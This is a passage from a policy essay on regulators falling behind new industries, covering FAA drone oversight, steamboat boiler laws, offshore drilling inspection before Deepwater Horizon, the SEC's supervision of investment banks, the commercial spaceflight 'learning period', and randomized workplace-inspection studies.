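| 2016 | More than 500,000 registrations | More than 100 in March alone | One or two drone contacts in each office, two outdated online courses | DOT Office of Inspector General |
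| 2018–19 | About 1.5 million small drones, by the FAA's estimate | More than 6,000 since 2014 | About 4,200 inspectors and technicians for all aviation, one compulsory online course | GAO, AVweb |
| 2024–26 | 837,513 registrations in November 2025 | 1,453 from April to December 2025, 921 from January to June 2026 | About 6,000 inspectors and technicians for all aviation in 2024, weekly webinars on drones | FAA, Magill, GAO |

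The FAA's drone registration figures are hard to compare over time. *American drone registration decline* (Rupprecht, 2021) reported that the published total had fallen by more than half. Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, thinks the agency had been counting every drone ever registered and switched to counting only current registrations in February 2021. The total has changed little since. The news site DroneXL (2022) put it at 854,694 in March 2022, and the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gave a slightly lower count for November 2025.

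The FAA still does not know how many drones people fly. In its forecast for 2026 to 2046, it estimates that the active hobby fleet in 2025 was about 1.6 million drones, with low and high estimates of 0.41 million and 1.93 million. Unlike airlines, drone operators have no general duty to report their flights, so the FAA surveys them. For 2025 it invited 321,696 operators, and just under 70,000 took part.

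Sightings are an even weaker measure. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, reports 601 for April to June 2026, but the number rises every summer and was 617 in the same months of 2025. There were fewer sightings in the last quarter of 2025 (304) than in the last quarter of 2019 (382). Some of the drones that inspectors failed to trace may never have existed. On 29 June 2026 the pilot of a JetBlue airliner approaching New York's Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage. Three days earlier a United Airlines crew had reported a possible drone near Newark, and the FAA and the police found no evidence of one.

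### Where the FAA did better

The FAA knew most about the flights that needed its permission, because a waiver application gives a name, a place and a plan that an inspector can check. *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2018) summarises another audit by the inspector general, which found that the FAA had set up a way to review waivers but struggled with the number of requests and with getting enough information from applicants. For ordinary flights near airports, the agency now uses an automated system that can approve a request at once. It issued 688,716 authorisations in the first 11 months of 2025 (reported by the news site Unmanned Airspace), more than any inspectorate could have handled by hand.

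Test programmes let the FAA watch riskier flights before allowing them generally. The first ran from 2017 to 2020. Its successor, BEYOND, recorded 70,563 flights in its first phase, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The inspector general thought that the FAA would have learned more if the participants and missions had been more varied, and that turnover among managers had hurt the programme. The second phase covers flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026).

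The FAA's main defence is the safety record. In 2019 it told GAO that there had been no reported deaths and very few injuries from small drones since it published the 2016 rule. It considered most small drones less risky than crewed aircraft and did not think they warranted more oversight at the time. On that view, it was reasonable to keep inspectors focused on airliners. The argument would be stronger if the FAA had known more about the hazard when it made that choice. In 2016 it was still studying what a drone would do to a large aircraft, and it didn't know what would happen if an engine sucked one in.

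The FAA also defended its preference for education over punishment. Its staff read a few hundred investigations and found that most of the operators had broken the rules without knowing it. However, they read only cases in which someone had identified the operator, so the sample left out people who knowingly broke the rules and avoided being identified.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Drone delivery and the inspection of long power lines are hard to do while the pilot keeps the drone in view, and companies have needed individual permission to fly out of the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine, 11 months after the deadline Congress had set for the proposal. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, and on 3 December the White House office that reviews regulations still had it, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA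 Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The proposal would change right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened this part of the draft for comments early in 2026. GAO has since found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

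GAO also asked the FAA in 2024 to work out how to provide live, networked data on drone locations, which the broadcast signals cannot provide over long distances. In May 2026 the FAA replied that the final Part 108 rule would settle who is responsible for this. GAO is keeping the recommendation open.

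## What happened where industries outgrew their inspectors?

Drone inspectors often could not find the operator they were looking for. Steamboats, oil rigs and investment banks are much easier to find, and American officials inspected all three, but they still certified boilers that later burst, approved the plan for an oil well that blew out, and met regularly with a bank that ran out of cash.

### Boilers and the Franklin Institute

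Steamboats spread quickly on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that passengers and crew travelled about 50 million person-miles there in 1825 and almost 600 million in 1838. The boats ran on high-pressure steam, and their boilers sometimes exploded.

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted science and the mechanical arts. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran them on a budget of $1,500. Historians consider the Treasury's funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

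Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen ignited. Others thought water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Between 1831 and 1836 Bache's team tested these ideas, at times by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved both. Adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure. The team also showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure.

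In 1836 Bache sent Congress a draft boiler law with 20 sections. Inspectors would test every boiler with water at three times its working pressure, and builders would have to use certain metals and plate of a minimum thickness. The test is fairly safe for the inspector because water hardly compresses and stores little energy, so a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding.

### The law of 1838

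Congress acted only after steamboat explosions in 1837 and early 1838 had killed hundreds of people, and it left out almost everything Bache had recommended. Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* of July 1838, a federal judge appointed an inspector when an owner asked for one. The owner paid five dollars for the hull inspection and five for the boiler inspection. The inspector had to give his opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the law did not require any test.

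The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in March 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, on the captain's word that everything was in good condition. They seldom if ever used the water test. The committee estimated that the country had about 1,000 steamboats and had records of 272 accidents and 1,921 deaths, 886 of them from boiler failures. It called for compulsory inspection by competent officers. But it explained explosions partly by water flashing into steam inside an overheated boiler, much like the theory that Bache had disproved four years earlier. The Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of his report.

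In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, asked customs officers and others how the law was working. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) summarises their complaints. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the candidates. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers. Inspectors competed for fees, and a captain could choose the most lenient one on his route. Modern experiments on who pays the auditor have found much the same problem.

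Prosecutors did not make up for weak inspection. They brought 18 cases in the law's first ten years and won nine convictions, and the government later remitted all or part of the penalty in six. One of the few technical rules may have been dangerous. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which could let the boiler water fall too low if the pump had also stopped.

### The law of 1852

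In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors with experience of steam navigation, at $1,500 a year each. Each of 25 districts had two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, on salaries between $200 and $2,000. That made 59 inspectors, though many probably had other work. Owners still paid a fee, but it went to the Treasury, and an inspector who took anything extra lost his job.

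The water test was now compulsory every year. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested it at 165, one and a half times the working pressure. This was half the margin Bache had recommended, and Mashaw found no scientific reason for the change. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke. An owner who failed an inspection could not try another district until he had made the repairs.

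The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852, two months before the law took effect on the main western rivers. Within a week they had agreed on forms and initial rules, and the Navy was making test pumps for them. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers, about 19 per inspector, and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

The Treasury was less successful with the Evans safety guard, a device containing an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the department, with strong support from scientists, put the guard on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bache had designed a similar device. But the guard apparently did not work well, and the engineers hated it because it took away their control of the machinery. It had gone out of use by the early 1860s.

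### How much did the law do?

An engineer who had campaigned for the steamboat law wrote to Scientific American in 1853 that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since it took effect that January (*The New Steamboat Law*). The Treasury later reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. The earlier figure came from newspapers and is probably too high, since newspapers in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure was double the true one, deaths fell by more than half.

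Langlois and colleagues used shipping directories to correct the newspaper counts, and compared explosions with the amount of travel. The totals below for boiler explosions on the western rivers can be calculated from their yearly figures.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832–38 | 61 | 723 | 22 | 257 |
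| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

Travel had been getting safer long before 1852. The economists found that the 1838 law made no measurable difference once they allowed for this trend, though it seems to have worked if one looks only at the first two rows. The 1852 law did make a measurable difference, with explosions per person-mile about 65% lower than predicted from the trend, the age of the boats and the crowding on board. The western rivers had 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier pattern had continued.

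Shortly before 1852, many boats had also adopted a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was stopped, and glass water gauges had become practical. The government had printed 10,000 copies of Burke's report, which included long extracts from Bache's. To test whether these changes explained the fall, the economists repeated the calculation as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, and found no effect. That is reasonable evidence that the law reduced explosions, though it rests on a few dozen yearly figures. But the gap between the actual and predicted explosion rates shrank from more than fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860, so the law seems to have sped up an improvement that was already happening.

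The economists suspect that federal research on boilers improved safety more in the long run than federal inspection did. Mashaw gives more credit to how the law was run, with permanent inspectors who could refuse a licence and make new rules. Americans knew about France's stricter technical standards, which had been in force since 1823.

Deaths per person-mile rose again after 1857 because each boiler explosion killed more people, although explosions stayed rare. Collisions also killed people. Scientific American counted 474 steamboat deaths in 1860, about 300 of them from a single collision on Lake Michigan. The supervising inspectors had asked Congress in 1853 to make all vessels carry lights, but Congress had not acted on any of their proposals.

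The steamboat *Sultana* had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying more than 2,000 people, many times its legal limit, when it exploded near Memphis in April 1865. Well over 1,000 people died, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. Congress gave the steamboat inspection service stronger central management in 1871. Even so, about 1,000 people died when the *General Slocum* burned in New York in 1904, and prosecutors charged two of the service's assistant inspectors, according to a letter published by the U.S. Coast Guard.

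### Offshore drilling before 2010

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The MMS leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs.

The offshore industry then moved into much deeper water. In the Gulf of Mexico, the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. The MMS had about 60 inspectors in the region in 2010, nearly the same as in 1985. The OCS Safety Oversight Board, which the Interior Department set up to review the agency, found that offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third. According to a press report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the board's figures were 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or about 55 facilities each, and five inspectors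 for 23 platforms off the West Coast, or about five each.

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was finishing BP's Macondo well in about 5,000 feet of water. The crew had cemented the bottom of the well to keep out oil and gas. To check the cement, they ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching whether it rose again. It did, which meant the cement had failed, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig explained it away. That night gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

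Government inspectors visited the rig on 1 April and found no violations. On 16 April the MMS received BP's plan for the final steps and approved it the same day. The presidential commission on the disaster explains, in a passage reprinted online as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), that no rule required a negative-pressure test or told crews how to run one. There were also no detailed rules for testing the cement. Inspectors worked from a checklist of existing rules, so even daily visits would not have caught an error in a test the checklist did not include.

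### Training, pay and revenue

The agency had no certification programme for its inspectors, who learned mostly on the job. Some told investigators that they relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. William Reilly, one of the commission's two chairmen, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology (*Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, Government Executive, 2010). Oil companies paid engineers far more than the government could, and the MMS had trouble recruiting them.

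Most of the oil drilling inspectors the oversight board interviewed said the industry often pressed them to report fewer violations, and they felt their managers did not support them, according to HuffPost's *Regulatory Capture Of Oil Drilling Agency Exposed In Report*. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted gifts such as sports tickets before 2007. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

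The MMS also had a conflict of interest built into its job. Its leases brought in about $13 billion a year, and both parties in Washington wanted the money and the oil. A safety rule that slowed drilling would mean less of each. The commission traced the weak rules to these pressures and did not put all the blame on the agency's staff.

In 1991, the US Minerals Management Service proposed that every offshore oil and gas company have a formal plan for managing safety. Britain and Norway already had stricter systems, partly because of fatal accidents in the North Sea. American companies objected, and the plans stayed voluntary until after the Macondo disaster. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

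Earlier governments had faced the same conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies, which opened in 1975. The NIH, as a funder of research, was reluctant to enforce its own rules on gene splicing. An agency with both jobs is regularly praised for the output it promotes but gets much less notice for preventing accidents.

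Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split in May 2010, a month after the explosion. He abolished the agency on 18 June and moved its work to a temporary successor, as the OCS Safety Oversight Board records. Revenue collection went to a separate office that October, and leasing and safety went to separate bureaus a year later. The department promised $29 million for more inspectors, better training and stronger enforcement, and Congress later allowed higher pay for engineers and geologists. New drilling rules made the negative-pressure test compulsory in October 2010.

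The commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a director who would serve a fixed term and be harder to remove for political reasons, but the new safety bureau did not get that protection. GAO found in *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) that the department had completed the reorganisation but still had difficulty carrying out the new requirements. The split took revenue collection away from the safety regulators, but the government still earned money from every barrel.

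### Five banks and a voluntary programme

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began supervising five investment banks in a new way. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley were each a group of companies. The SEC had long regulated the American subsidiaries that traded for customers, but it had no general legal power over the parent companies or many of their other businesses.

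A new European rule required large foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, either at home or in Europe, and the banks preferred the SEC. If they let it examine the whole group, they could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital the trading subsidiary needed. The SEC expected this to reduce the deductions for risky assets, one part of the calculation, by about 40% on average. The banks joined the SEC's programme by choice and could leave it.

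SEC staff met each bank's risk managers every month and received regular financial reports, whereas bank regulators kept teams of examiners permanently inside the largest commercial banks. By 2008 the SEC's programme had about 25 staff. The New York Times reported that only seven of them were assigned to examine the parent companies, which together held more than $4 trillion in assets. In 2007 the SEC moved the inspections from one division to another, and the newspaper reported that the new team had completed none by September 2008.

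Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. On Monday 10 March it had about $18 billion in cash and assets it could quickly sell, and by Thursday night it had about $2 billion. Lenders had refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the bank that weekend, with help from the Federal Reserve.

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published his report on Bear Stearns in September. The bank had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements all along, so he questioned whether they were adequate. SEC staff had also noticed several warning signs. The bank held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed and had borrowed about $33 for every dollar of its own, but the SEC did not make it reduce either. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks before finishing its first inspection of them. It had also let the banks' internal auditors do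 some work on risk controls that the rules assigned to outside auditors, and it had too few people to check the results.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox had argued in March that Bear Stearns had enough capital and failed because lenders lost confidence in it. His argument has some merit, since hardly any regulator at the time had planned for a bank that could not borrow against good collateral. Several of the banks had also been at least as deep in debt in 1998, before the 2004 rule that many people blame for letting them borrow more. The inspector general's finding is still damaging, because the staff had seen the concentration in mortgages and did nothing about it.

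By late September none of the five remained an independent investment bank under the SEC's supervision. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve. On 26 September Cox ended the programme, saying it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". That claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Citigroup also needed a rescue in 2008 despite compulsory supervision and resident examiners. Besides being voluntary, the SEC's programme was short of staff and used the wrong test.

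### Why steamboat inspection recovered

The number of inspectors explains only part of these failures. The SEC had about five staff for each bank, a far better ratio than the steamboat service had in 1856, when the service was doing fairly well. But a steamboat inspector could test a boiler in a day, while a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets could change its position every hour.

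In all three industries, the inspectors depended on the people they inspected. Steamboat owners chose and paid their inspectors, oil companies decided how to test their own wells, and banks supplied both the risk models and some of the auditors. Major reform also came only after a disaster. The MMS had proposed safety plans and Bache had drafted a law years earlier, but neither got far until after deadly accidents.

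The steamboat service recovered partly because it had a tested method ready. The supervising inspectors did not have to work out how boilers fail, and they could order pumps in their first week. Bache had described the method, a water test, in 1836, but it did little good for the next 16 years because nobody had to use it and owners could shop for an easier inspector. It began to save lives once salaried inspectors applied it and could bar boats that failed from carrying passengers.

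Offshore regulators were in a similar position, since oil companies already ran negative-pressure tests and the government could write them into its rules within months. Financial regulators had a harder job because the banks had passed the existing test and there was no agreed way to measure whether a bank could survive a run by its secured lenders. International regulators published a standard for this in December 2010, more than two years after the SEC's programme ended.

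## What is the case for waiting?

People were harmed when regulators fell behind steamboats, oil rigs and investment banks, but governments can also do damage by moving early. They may design tests for the wrong danger, as NIH did when it guarded against a laboratory bacterium that proved harmless. Rules written for the first few products may become standards that better designs cannot meet, and a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor. Experts who join an inspectorate stop working on the technology. An agency with staff but little to inspect may look for something to regulate.

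The US Congress found much of this persuasive when private companies began flying people into space. Since 2004 it has barred the FAA from making most rules to protect the people on board, and the ban now runs until 2028.

### The learning period

In June 2004 SpaceShipOne made the first private crewed spaceflight. That December Congress gave the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, authority over the safety of people on commercial spacecraft during launch and re-entry. The same law suspended most of that authority for eight years because Congress feared stifling a new industry, according to the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space.

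Under the law, the suspension is a "learning period." The FAA could still make rules to protect the public, set basic medical and training requirements, and restrict a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board or come close to doing so. For everything else, Congress relied on informed consent. A company must tell passengers in writing about the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record, and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

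Congress has extended the learning period at least seven times, first to 2015 and then to 2023. Four short extensions kept it in place until the end of 2024, and a defence bill that December extended it to 1 January 2028.

Companies that fly people have some good reasons to support the extensions. Their vehicles have little in common. SpaceX sends a capsule into orbit on top of a rocket, while Virgin Galactic drops a winged craft from an aircraft and glides it back to a runway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), a senior SpaceX executive told the Senate in 2023 that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow technologies that would make flights safer. The FAA's industry advisory committee said that year that the industry would not be ready for rules until flights were routine and frequent,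 which might take decades.

### SpaceShipTwo

On 31 October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight by Scaled Composites, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the copilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early and that Scaled Composites had not guarded against a single human error causing a disaster. It also found that the FAA staff who first approved the test flights had failed to notice that the company's hazard analysis did not properly cover human error.

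This is the only accident so far that has allowed the FAA to regulate occupant safety during the learning period. The FAA made no such rules, and the investigators had not asked for any. Their eight recommendations to the FAA led to revised inspection procedures and a new industry committee on standards, among other changes. The FAA already required the hazard analysis and its reviewers missed the gap, so the accident is fairly good evidence for building expertise early but weak evidence for writing rules early.

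The FAA had also published recommended safety practices two months before the accident, and updated them in September 2023 (Bailey and Puri, 2024, *FAA’s Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety*). Companies do not have to follow them, but the learning period did not stop the FAA from working out what a safe vehicle looks like.

### The RAND study

In 2015 Congress ordered an independent study of whether the commercial human spaceflight industry and the government were ready for a safety system that might include rules. The FAA paid the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to do the study. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) draws on published evidence and on interviews with officials, companies and standards bodies during 2022. One of its two peer reviewers, George Nield, used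 to run the FAA's space office.

Congress asked the researchers to use readiness indicators that the FAA had drawn up in 2017. The table lists the main ones and what Ligor and colleagues found.

| What the FAA proposed to look at | Examples of indicators | Findings in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's readiness | Why people fly, how many companies fly them, evidence of unsafe flights, whether insurers will cover them | Mostly adventure travel, a small industry that was starting to grow, one fatal accident in 30 flights |
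| The industry's own safety system | Reporting of near misses, shared standards, checks on compliance | Some published standards, but no common set, and each company kept its practices private |
| The government's readiness | The FAA's legal authority, its expertise in human spaceflight | Authority suspended, too few staff to take on new rules |

The FAA had set no targets for the indicators, so nobody could say whether the industry had met them. One indicator was also circular, since it measured the government's readiness for the learning period to end by whether the period was still in force. In 2019 the FAA used the indicators to conclude that no activity was ready for a new safety system. By 2023 it argued that both the industry and the agency were ready, but the companies disagreed.

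The companies also had a reason not to make progress on the list. Agreeing on shared standards would probably make flights safer, but it might also persuade the FAA that the industry was ready for regulation.

The flight record was too short to settle the question either. By October 2022 there had been seven commercial orbital flights, with no deaths or serious injuries. Even if each flight had a one-in-three chance of disaster, there would be about a 6% chance that all seven would be safe. Suborbital flights, which reach space without going into orbit, had one catastrophic failure in 36 by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. By comparison, NASA asks companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated risk of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270.

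Ligor and colleagues decided the indicators were not enough and borrowed five tests from research on energy technology. They asked whether companies understood how the government makes rules, how certain rules were to come, whether rules could support the technology as well as safety, what they would cost, and whether they were politically acceptable. The companies understood the process well, and most people expected rules eventually. Many thought Congress would demand rules almost at once if passengers died, which is a bad way to write them.

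Companies feared that rules would cost them money and expose trade secrets, but none could estimate the cost. The researchers saw this as a reason to let the FAA draft rules, so that somebody could. That is reasonable, but it would be unfair to hold the missing figure against the companies, since nobody can estimate the cost of an unwritten rule. The study also had no estimate of how many injuries rules would prevent.

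Some interviewees compared spaceflight to skydiving or rock climbing, where adults choose the risk. The comparison is weaker than it looks because American courts and state laws require adventure sports operators to take reasonable care, and a signed waiver does not always protect a careless operator.

The study recommended letting the learning period end in October 2023 and giving the FAA more staff and money at the same time. It also recommended a committee of industry and outside experts to prepare for regulation, and a confidential way to collect safety data. It proposed no particular rule and no date for one. The study found no evidence that the learning period had helped the industry develop standards. Some interviewees worried that the period was keeping the FAA from gaining the experience it would need later, and officials found it hard to assign staff to prepare rules they could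 not issue.

### Where it stands in 2026

Congress went against the recommendation and kept extending the period. Some members wanted a longer extension, and SpaceNews reported on a House bill that would have moved the end date to October 2031.

The FAA set up the committee in April 2023. Its findings were still not public in May 2025, but the agency's website now lists the *Human Space Flight Occupant Safety Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (SpARC 460) Recommendation Report*, with the status "open". The FAA had estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the committee's start, including 18 months for the committee's work. If the remaining steps have to wait until January 2028, the same pace would produce a rule around mid-2031.

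The office that would write it has had trouble keeping people. GAO found in 2024 that it regularly had fewer staff than its budget allowed, and press reports in April 2025 said that its head was taking the Trump administration's resignation offer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a hiring push, but to speed up launch and re-entry licensing. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules on aborting rocket flights and on the risks of re-entry, and that a wider overhaul of licensing is due in 2027. The FAA still may not issue general rules on the safety of people on board.

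### The internet in the 1990s

People who argue for waiting often point to the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. A year earlier, Congress had protected websites from most liability for what their users post.

Defenders such as Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, credit this approach with the success of American internet companies, which could launch products without asking permission. Vermeer thinks a similar model may suit AI that poses minimal risk. Critics such as Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard professor, argue that companies used the freedom to build businesses on collecting personal data. On her account, the companies were rich and hard to restrain by the time most people understood what was happening, as in the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma. Both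 may be right, and we have no internet that was regulated early to compare with ours.

The government did look at what the companies were doing, though. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, surveyed about 1,400 websites. In a random sample of commercial sites, only 14% told visitors anything about how they handled personal information. The commission gave the industry more time to regulate itself and checked again, and in May 2000 a majority of its members asked Congress for a privacy law. A modest survey had been enough to find the problem, but nobody was required to act on it, and Congress didn't pass a law.

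### Which arguments also apply to inspectors

The worry about freezing designs applies mostly to rules. An engineer who studies a capsule and writes down what could go wrong does not stop anyone from building a different one. But advice can later become part of the rules. The FAA wants standards bodies to build on its recommended practices, and the law requires it to consider industry standards when it eventually writes rules, so a poor choice made in 2023 could become a rule without anyone reconsidering it.

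Early rules are also the main way regulation favours established companies. Inspection does this too, to a lesser extent, because a company needs staff to answer the inspector's questions. Some of RAND's interviewees said start-ups lacked the staff to take part fully in drafting rules.

The argument about scarce experts does apply to early capacity. The FAA's space office had around 110 staff in 2022, and the SpaceX executive told the Senate that it was already overwhelmed by licensing launches. Every engineer it moves to passenger safety leaves fewer for licensing. A fairly small budget increase would help. The 2023 budget for commercial space operations rose by $5.4 million to $37.9 million, and the increase was meant to cover up to 40 new posts for licensing and human spaceflight. Experienced people are harder to find than money, because only a few organisations have ever flown people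 to space, and the companies need the same engineers.

The most serious problem for early inspectors is testing for the wrong danger. The FAA's staff know most about protecting people on the ground, and RAND's interviewees doubted that this had prepared them to judge passenger safety. An inspector trained on space capsules might also be poorly prepared to assess a winged craft with a movable tail.

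Staff can retrain, but a test for the wrong danger can reassure people who ought to be worried, as the capital requirement did with Bear Stearns. A passenger who reads that nobody has certified the rocket at least knows not to rely on an inspection. Early inspectors can limit this risk by publishing what they did not check and by withholding certificates until they have a test that has caught real faults.

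The FAA's record gives little support to the idea that an idle agency invents work. The agency could legally have regulated after the SpaceShipTwo accident but did not. In 2023 it did ask for its powers back, but by then there had been more flights in under three years than in the previous seventeen. One agency is a poor test, however, especially one with a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as oversee it. Congress removed the FAA's similar duty to promote airlines in 1996, after a major accident.

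A drawback of waiting, which its supporters tend not to mention, is that the companies have shared little of what they have learned about their vehicles. They would not show RAND their safety standards or even the consent forms that passengers sign, saying these might contain trade secrets. American law protects safety information that airlines volunteer to the government, but it has no similar protection for spaceflight. RAND's proposal for confidential data collection would probably need a new law and would require companies to report. It is therefore an early rule, and companies could object to it for some of the same reasons they object to other early rules, but it would leave them free to design their spacecraft as they like.

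## What do experiments show about when inspection works?

The arguments for hiring inspectors early and for waiting both depend on how much inspectors change what firms do, and case histories can't settle that. In an industry with hundreds of similar sites, researchers can compare inspected sites with uninspected ones. The comparison is fair if a lottery decides which sites are inspected, because any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance.

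### Random safety inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces tend to be dangerous, so inspected sites look worse than others. Injuries also tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits, so an inspection may seem to have caused the drop. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used those inspections to get around both problems.

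The researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones, matching each pair by industry, region and number of employees. Every firm had a single site and at least ten workers. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the firm to improve them, so a workplace can become safer while more injuries appear in its log.

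Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the uninspected ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Employment grew 2.7% more at the inspected firms, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since the data fit anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

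The US Department of Labor reviewed Levine's study and rated its evidence "moderate". It disagreed with his statement to Congress that he had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. A lottery selected the firms to inspect, but the researchers had no list of the firms that had entered and lost. They had to choose a comparison group from all uninspected firms, and it may have included some that the lottery picked but inspectors skipped. The department's rating seems fair, although injuries followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

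The same three researchers later studied a programme in which OSHA, the federal safety agency, used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from a list of the country's most hazardous ones outside construction. The lottery covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that being picked reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over about four years. Inspectors reached only 80% of the workplaces picked, and among those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, luck alone would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that researchers usually accept.

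In a further analysis, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably arises because OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces not selected for inspection within the next three years anyway. This made the two groups more alike, and the smaller estimate doesn't adjust for it. But the researchers had committed to the smaller estimate before they saw the results. The federal study also relied on OSHA's own injury data, which Levine had deliberately avoided in California, and better record-keeping after a visit could have hidden some of the benefit.

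Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries by 4% to 10%. Neither study measured deterrence, the effect of firms behaving better because an inspector might come.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

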